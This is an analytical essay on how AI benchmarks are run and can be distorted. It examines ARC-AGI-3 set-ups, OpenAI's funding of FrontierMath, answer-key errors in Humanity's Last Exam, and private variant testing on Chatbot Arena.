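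In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on hidden games, the best verified result at the time. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the official set-up had held down its scores. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories instead of losing them. Outside researchers also got much higher scores from existing models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. Their 99% is for the easier public games, and the foundation does not accept scores on those games as evidence of progress towards AGI.

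By September, ARC Prize was publishing two official scores. One comes from its standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other uses a "provider adapter", which gives the model the two features OpenAI had recommended. The timing suggests that OpenAI's complaint led to the change, but does not prove it. The complaint had some merit, because developers building products on these models can use the same features. But OpenAI's score in the standard set-up also rose, from 7.78% with GPT-5.6 to 62.7% with Astra, so the earlier model's weakness explains much of its low score.

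The set-up still makes a big difference to the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of December 4. In the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With adapters, Astra scored 100% and Argon 97.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 20 points to 2.5.

How ARC Prize measures efficiency matters even more. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels, but the foundation doesn't count the reasoning a model does between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers around $20 a game ($115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved), so Astra cost about seventeen times as much.

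### Who controls the test

No company writes ARC-AGI, but the foundation behind it has some ties to AI companies. When it announced o3's score, it was planning to design later tests with OpenAI. Its first funding came from its founders and other individuals, but in November 2025 ARC Prize (2025) announced its first donations from AI laboratories, to improve ARC-AGI-3 and pay for its technical systems. It said that every donor had accepted its standard policy and that donations would not affect testing. The scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 support this, since models from four leading companies did very poorly on the test that the laboratories' donations had helped to build.

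In 2025 the foundation's founders, Chollet and Knoop, started Ndea, a company that is trying to build AI that learns as efficiently as people. Defining AGI as efficient learning suits their company much as defining it by "economically valuable work" suits OpenAI, though both definitions came before the businesses.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that whoever runs a private test has sole authority over its questions, access and scoring. ARC Prize recognises only scores it has checked on hidden tasks and lists self-reported results separately. It limits its discretion by publishing its testing code, the models' outputs and their costs, and an academic panel reviews its methods. Its rules are not always consistent. According to the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, only systems costing less than $10,000 to run appear there, but Astra's standard run cost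 $26,000. To test a company's model, ARC Prize must send hidden games to that company's servers. It accepts a small risk of leaks and keeps another 55 games for the offline contest.

### Whether the test disciplines the companies

The companies kept entering ARC-AGI even though it made them look bad, which is the best evidence that an outsider can discipline them. ARC Prize also made them compete on cost as well as score. After o3, it required a cost figure with every result, so readers could see that the model's extra 12 points had taken 172 times as much computing.

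OpenAI still decided when to draw attention to the test. It promoted ARC-AGI when o3 scored 87.5%, and when GPT-5.6 did badly it published a criticism of the test's set-up. Its announcement of Astra highlighted the higher of the model's two scores, as EconoTimes (October 2026) notes, and the company reported no result for GDPval, its own test of paid work. OpenAI has therefore used Chollet's test for publicity without adopting his definition of intelligence.

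The puzzles are also a narrow sample of learning. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that the test covered a limited range of tasks and lacked evidence of its validity. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch in 90 minutes, using little besides the puzzles. The model beat many large language models on the first version of the test. This was efficient learning of the kind Chollet wanted to encourage, but the model could do nothing else, so a respectable score is weak evidence of general intelligence. The games have a similar limit. A successful attempt typically took a person eight minutes, whereas learning a trade takes years and depends on remembering earlier lessons, and Astra keeps no memory from one game to the next.

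ARC Prize has also been accused of moving the target. It announced a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, in the same post as o3's record, and was already working on a fourth version when models reached 100% on the third. The foundation replies that the series measures the gap between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target". It had also been developing ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, well before o3. In 2024 it said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

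This answers the accusation of bad faith well, because it sets out in advance what would end the series. But the designers look for tasks that current models cannot do, so a very low score at launch shows that a gap exists but is weak evidence of how wide it is in general. ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in less than nine months. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so the foundation will need to show that ordinary people can pass the new test to keep to its own rule.

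## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: who pays for the test and who sees the questions

At the December 2024 launch where o3 set its ARC-AGI record, OpenAI also announced that the model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, had released the test the month before, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" only on the day of the o3 launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

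### What OpenAI paid for

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A model can run Python code while it works. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets a point if the answer is correct, even without a proof.

After contributors complained, Epoch AI described its deal with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several potential funders for the full version. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and provided money and technical expertise. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions and answers. Anthropic, for example, can get a score from Epoch but can't look at the questions its model got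 wrong without that permission.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public. It asked before releasing the test in November, and OpenAI agreed shortly before the o3 launch. The contract let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch did not do so systematically, and many of them did not know. The Decoder reported that most believed only Epoch would use their problems. Some might have refused to do the work if they had known it was for OpenAI.

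OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems. Fortune asked whether OpenAI had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied by the time Meyer (2025) published *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The title quotes Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose the business arrangements and any direct or indirect use of the material. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, later wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

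Marcus was right to ask about indirect use, because a company can raise its score without training on any of the questions. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any given problem. On a test of 290 problems, their scores will vary by luck, and the best of the 20 will typically get about 30%. If the company releases that version and reports its score, it overstates the model's ability by about five points. A company can run this comparison whenever it likes if it has the answers, but not if it has to ask Epoch for each score.

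Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, and he was probably right. But a test like this is supposed to convince people who don't already trust the company. In December 2024 their only protection was a verbal promise they had not heard of, so OpenAI could lose their trust even if it misused nothing.

### What the holdout set can show

When OpenAI announced o3's score of 25.2%, Epoch had no finished set of problems with which to check it. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, at first wrote as if Epoch already had a holdout set that OpenAI had never seen. Glazer said Epoch was still developing one and could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on that set. Epoch then explained that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions.

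The holdout set eventually grew to 53 problems. Epoch had by then added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned, and the original problems had become Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact split, along with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on each part:

| Part of the test | Problems | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
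|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, main part | 237 | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, holdout | 53 | Yes | No | 42% |
| Tier 4, main part | 28 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Tier 4, holdout | 20 | No | No | 55% |

If OpenAI had exploited its access, its model should score higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the holdout problems. It scored 10 points higher on Tiers 1–3 but 30 points lower on Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. Because the holdout has only 53 problems, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison can't rule out a fairly large advantage.

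The 52% score is more reassuring than the gap. A model that had memorised the solutions to 237 problems would have solved nearly all of them, but this one failed about half. That is good evidence against training on the answers, though not against using the test to choose between versions of the model.

### Two scores for o3

Epoch ran its own test of o3 after OpenAI released the model. Results published on April 18, 2025 showed that the released model solved only about 10% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). A news report that BusinessGhana republished lists several possible reasons.

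OpenAI may have used more computing power in its test than Epoch did. OpenAI had also tested a different model from the one it released. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the released model was "tuned for chat/product use" and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

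The problems may have differed too, since the November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 and Epoch's later version had 290, but this can't be the whole explanation. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and the same model had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 16%.

Leaked answers don't explain the gap well, because OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so memorised answers should have helped the released model in Epoch's test. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI advertised the performance of an expensive, unreleased system and released a cheaper one to customers. The 25.2% was still badly misleading for someone deciding whether to buy o3.

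### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish this information. It went further with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved problems for which it took a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a charity set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife. Epoch offers to sell access to the programs that check solutions on the same terms to everyone, and "not exclusively to any entity".

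Epoch also listed in advance what would make a solution less impressive, such as a model finding an old result that already solved most of the problem. In a similar case later, on Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently took a shortcut on one problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

The new terms did not cancel the old contract. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) notes that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

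### Whether money bends the results

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) makes the general argument that industry funding warps research, whether or not anyone intends it to. It compares technology companies with cigarette makers, whose Council for Tobacco Research gave hundreds of millions of dollars to scientists. Much of that research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Researchers who need grants learn which proposals succeed and write more like them, so the funder influences which questions get studied even if nobody falsifies results.

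To show how common such funding is, Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer scientists at four leading universities. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. The share was 58% (19 of 33) among those who had published on AI ethics, but it was also 58% among AI researchers in general, so there is no sign here that the companies singled out likely critics. They could not classify another 118 people, and they did not compare the work of funded and unfunded researchers. The study therefore shows that many researchers have a conflict of interest, but not that it changed their findings. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the tobacco analogy is imperfect, partly because the harms of AI are much harder to demonstrate than those of smoking.

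Epoch is a useful test of the argument because it kept publishing results about its own sponsor. It gave o3 less than half the score that OpenAI had announced. When OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 13%, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* pointed out that its lead over a Google model was one problem and not statistically significant. Epoch's own index of AI ability, reported in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, put GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics in September 2026 but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. It is hard to see much favouritism in this record. (In 2025 Epoch's testing work had a separate funder, the UK's AI Security Institute.)

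The argument that companies influence benchmarks is stronger when applied to the choice of what to test. Epoch has found that Claude models are weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest, so a famous mathematics test suits OpenAI better than Anthropic. But Epoch already had a pilot before OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems, so OpenAI may only have paid for a test it already liked. The money most clearly affected what Epoch told the public, because Epoch accepted a contract that let OpenAI decide when its sponsorship would be disclosed.

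Abdalla and Abdalla think that disclosing a conflict of interest reveals a problem without solving it, and they would end or severely limit financial ties between companies and academics. For FrontierMath, early disclosure would have helped a lot, because the mathematicians could have refused to take part, but it would not have given rivals equal access or produced a holdout set. Funding free of industry influence is also hard to find. Schmidt Sciences is not an AI company, but Abdalla and Abdalla give Schmidt's funding of academics as an example of industry influence.

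### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI identified themselves from the start as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam. The Center is the nonprofit behind the ten-ability AGI score, and Scale AI sells training data to AI developers. Their paper in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. About 41% of the questions are mathematical. Others ask for a translation from an ancient script or the number of paired tendons that a small hummingbird bone supports.

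Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to try each question on several leading models, and could submit it only if the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Two rounds of expert review reduced these to the final 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting models that had over-trained on the public questions.

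Because of this filter, the models of the time were almost certain to do badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, and the makers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The filter also distorts comparisons between models. If the makers remove every question that model A can answer but don't test model B, the exam can still include questions that B can answer, so B may score higher even if the two are equally good.

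Later models have done much better. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published a comparison in which Astra scored 57.2% and a competitor's model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.0%, both with tools such as web search. The test's makers warn that even a high score would not by itself suggest AGI. The paper mostly calls the test HLE and mentions the grand original name only in passing.

Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI when it built Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 he moved to Meta to run its AI work, and Meta bought a large stake in Scale. In 2026 critics complained that Meta was reporting scores on a test its own head of AI had helped create. The complaint is reasonable as a demand for disclosure, because the Nature paper on the exam came out months after Wang's move but lists him only under Scale AI.

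It is a weak explanation for Meta's scores, though, because anyone can download the 2,500 public questions. Meta has no exclusive right to them like OpenAI's right to FrontierMath. Ties to Scale might conceivably help a company learn about the private questions, but outsiders would find that hard to prove or rule out.

### Wrong answers in both tests

A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong will also keep questions with errors in the answer key. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong answer in the key. The models correctly answer 800 of the 950 sound questions, and the filter removes those 800. The models almost never match the 50 wrong answers, so all 50 stay. Faulty questions now make up 50 of the remaining 200, so their share has risen from 5% to 25% before any expert has looked at them.

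Expert review should catch these mistakes, but the reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with human experts and its own software. It found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

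One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that chemists have made only a few atoms of the element, that it would probably be a solid, and that some doubt it is "noble".

The exam's makers responded with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the makers considered closer to FutureHouse's method. The two sides' estimates were therefore not far apart, and either figure is a serious problem for a test used to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

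In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had contained an error.

Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which builds its own models, and they used AI models to help find and repair mistakes. Their corrections may therefore favour answers that models already give, although human experts made the final decisions. Even allowing for this, the original exam clearly understated what the models could do.

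FrontierMath also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's summary that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. For the benchmark's first year and a half, these errors, too, had made AI models look less capable than they were, including those of OpenAI, which funded it.

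FutureHouse and Alibaba could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are public, but few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could check FrontierMath. A blog post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, describes another drawback of secrecy. If a new model's score jumps from 30% to 60%, people who can't see the problems can't tell whether the model has reached a higher level of mathematics or has solved more problems that turned out to need few ideas.

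### Checking the scores against unsolved problems

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that the score listed for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours, a drop of four problems. It then rose to 83%, while Astra's score stayed the same. The page later showed 87.8% again.

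OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes so that users could compare the models properly. Some of its other changes favoured Anthropic. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also found that OpenAI had published hardly any details of some of its evaluations.

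None of this casts doubt on Astra's result. Anthropic has no access to the private problems, yet its model solved about 36 of the 41. OpenAI's privileged access could explain at most part of a four-problem lead, not the rise from 13% about a year earlier.

Proofs of unsolved problems are even better evidence, because no answer key exists to leak. Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics in August 2026, before its release, as the blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

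With the launch, OpenAI published a result on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for about a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. About 60 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked for a day and a half to improve a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about primes, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

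The exaggeration claim therefore looks wrong for mathematics. A critic in early 2025 could reasonably suspect that FrontierMath scores reflected leaked answers or clever selection, but models have since done work that no mathematician had managed, and recognising it did not require a benchmark.

These successes don't show how often the models fail. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but ten solved problems are stronger evidence of ability if the company tried 12 than if it tried 500. A fixed set of problems shows both successes and failures. In June, three months before Astra's release, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI had solved six of ten unseen problems in a test called First Proof, short of what top mathematicians can do.

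*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures associated with Paul Erdős for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra settled two of the conjectures, a score of 3%. The same model had solved nearly all of Tier 4, so a near-perfect score there does not mean a model can settle hard research questions on demand.

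The small budget may also have held Astra back. By the end of October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Future models may learn those proofs in training. Epoch therefore plans to compare them only on conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended, so the test will shrink each time a company does well on it.

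## Chatbot Arena: private testing on a public leaderboard

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 to rank chatbots by public vote. Visitors to the website ask whatever they like and choose the better of two answers. There is no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. Within two years, the site had become the AI industry's favourite leaderboard, and Meta was privately testing dozens of unreleased models on it. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

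### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie, and then learns which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the models were anonymous at the time, which stops people from voting for a model just because they like the brand.

A plain count of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, and the chance that model i beats model j is

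P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If model A beats model B in 60 battles out of 100, its odds are 60 to 40, so its strength is 1.5 times B's and its rating is about 70 points higher (400 × log₁₀(1.5)). If B beats model C equally often, the method predicts that A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a 69% chance of winning, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

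Small rating gaps mean very little to a user. A model rated 10 points above another should win about 51.4% of their battles.

### What the critics found

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. To find private tests, they collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Such answers are sometimes wrong, so the counts of private tests are estimates.

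They found 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the three months and Amazon came third, while the start-up Reka had one and university laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image questions, bringing its total to 43. A company could see how each variant scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

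Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Each appearance gives the developer a real user's question, which a company can keep if it runs the model on its own servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

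Those questions are useful for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena conversations. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
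|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model more than doubled its wins on questions like Arena's, but its score on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly, so it had apparently learned little beyond how to do well on Arena. Arena's questions also recur. Of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company that has one month's questions can predict some of the next month's.

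Singh and colleagues' complaint that Arena removed models is less damaging. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary models, so the difference in treatment was modest.

Removals can still distort the ratings, because the mix of questions changes over time. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was excellent at Russian but was removed in 2023 would keep a rating based mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three.

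The researchers also tested Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B, without telling the organisers that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Aya belongs to Cohere, which builds AI models that compete on the leaderboard, and several of the researchers worked there. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model less often than rival models. Their co-authors came from universities including Princeton and Stanford, and the team disclosed Cohere's role. Cohere had a motive to find fault with Arena, but it also had nearly 200,000 conversations from its own entries, which most outside researchers could not have obtained.

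### How much the best score flatters a model

As with FrontierMath, choosing the best of many scores raises the published score even if every variant is equally good. On Arena, scores vary by chance depending on who votes and what they ask.

For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error of its rating, a measure of its typical random error, is roughly 347/√n points after n votes. With 1,000 votes that is 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the luckiest of several equally good variants will on average exceed its true rating by these amounts:

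| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points after 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A model with a 22-point lead over another wins only 53% of their battles, but that lead can move it up several places. Most of the gain from testing private variants comes from the first few, so even a strict limit on their number would leave some of that gain.

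This kind of luck fades if people keep voting after the release. After 3,000 new votes, the original 1,000 make up only a quarter of the total, and the 22-point excess shrinks to between five and six points. By then, however, the company has already received its launch-day press coverage.

Real variants differ in quality because developers train them differently, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-rated one is genuine. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 11-point error raises the standard deviation of their measured ratings to √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points. The highest measured rating will then be about 46 points above the average, with around 35 of those points reflecting a real difference and 11 due to luck.

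The 35 points won't disappear, because Arena's voters prefer that variant. But the company chose it because it pleased those voters, and a variant better at legal research or long documents could easily have lost.

Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The gain depends on how much the variants differ, which outsiders don't know.

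### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with an impressive Arena result for one of its models, Maverick. The model on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the version that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site for testing.

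The date in the experimental model's name suggests that it was one of the 27 variants from March, though Singh and colleagues do not establish this. OpenAI's released o3 also differed from the version that earned its famous scores, but Meta's case is worse because Meta had adapted its model to the people judging it. Developers who chose Maverick for its leaderboard rank were relying on votes for a different model.

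LMArena said the problem was that Meta had interpreted the leaderboard's policy differently. That was generous to Meta, but LMArena had also listed the model without making sure it was publicly available.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed much of the evidence.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply | Assessment |
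|---|---|---|
| Some companies had an unstated right to private tests | The policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle | Right about anonymous tests, less so about testing many variants at once |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Convincing about luck |
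| Identical models got different scores | The margins of error overlap | Correct, but a company can still choose the luckier score |
| Open-source models got under 9% of the data | Open models got 40.9% | Mostly a difference in definitions |
| Arena data can improve results by 112% | The test was Arena-Hard, with an AI judge, not Arena | Correct, though Arena-Hard predicts Arena rankings very well |
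| The largest companies' models appear more often | The site shows the best models more often to please users | A sensible reason, but it still gives those companies more data |

The estimate of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes the standard error is a little over six points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally strong variants would exceed its true rating by about 14 points.

The dispute over open models largely disappears when both sides count the same categories. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

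The original policy from LMSYS (2024), the Berkeley group that then ran the site, allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously and receive the ratings in private. After the criticism, LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, so the old wording can't have been very clear. LMArena added that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the claim that Arena favoured all the big companies, although at least four of Cohere's entries were part of the study. An equal right to private tests also does little to help university laboratories that don't know about it.

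Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the organisers had avoided the question of cherry-picking. The organisers replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, but this rule allows a company to test 27 variants and keep 26 scores to itself. Willison wanted a note beside each leading model showing how many variants its developer had tested and how they scored, which seems an easy and reasonable fix.

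### The rules now

Arena has since changed several rules, including one that directly addresses what Meta did. Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants an early score on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

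Arena now treats a score that includes votes from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. That should remove most of the luck from the score. Arena also gives each model a range of possible ranks, based on the margins of error, so readers can see when two models are too close to separate. Since June 2025, it has kept a public list of retired models.

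But companies may still test several variants in private, and the policy sets no numerical limit. Singh and colleagues had suggested at most three at a time, with every score made public. Arena still gives the results of anonymous tests only to the developer. The new rules therefore do much more to address luck and switched models than to keep companies from choosing a variant that suits the voters.

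Arena's promises to share data have become weaker. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised that from July 2025 the company would share all the votes behind the leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce it. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". That fraction could still include every vote behind the leaderboard, but the company no longer commits to this.

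### From university project to company

The organisers started a company in April 2025, the same month as the Maverick affair. Until then they had relied on volunteers, academic money and sponsors, according to Zhang's *LMArena* (2025). That September the company launched its first paid service, AI Evaluations, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users.

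| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $0.6 billion | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla led Arena's latest funding round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The University of California's investment arm helped lead the first two.

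The companies that Arena ranks also pay it. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and Zhang adds Anthropic and Meta. In 2025 LMArena promised that its business would never come "at the cost of community trust or great science". When Arena announced its October 2026 funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in actual use, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

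No public evidence suggests that a customer can buy a higher rank. Voters don't know which models they are judging, the code that calculates the ratings is public, and Arena's customers are rivals who would complain if one of them got special treatment. Crudely rigging the rankings would also endanger the reputation that makes the service worth paying for.

The paid service could affect the rankings in a less direct way. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) quotes Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, as saying that the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms such as Scale AI, which help developers improve their models with human feedback. It also reports that customers pay based on usage. Arena therefore ranks models and sells their makers information about what its voters like. A laboratory with a large budget can buy more of this help than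 a university can. To the extent that private tests are part of the paid service, Arena would also lose money by limiting them.

### What a preference vote measures

A vote records which answer the person who asked the question liked better. For a birthday poem, being liked is close to being good. But someone who asks for a proof or a diagnosis often can't tell which answer is correct, and may choose the one that looks more thorough. A model therefore counts as intelligent on this test if it satisfies its users, whether or not they are good judges of its answers.

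Arena's own staff found that appearance mattered. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the length of the answers and their use of headings, bold type and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation. They measured the difference in length as

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

For answers of 600 and 400 words, z is 0.2. If a difference of this size is worth 40 points based on the votes, the calculation attributes those points to length rather than to the model. Length had by far the largest effect of the features tested. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

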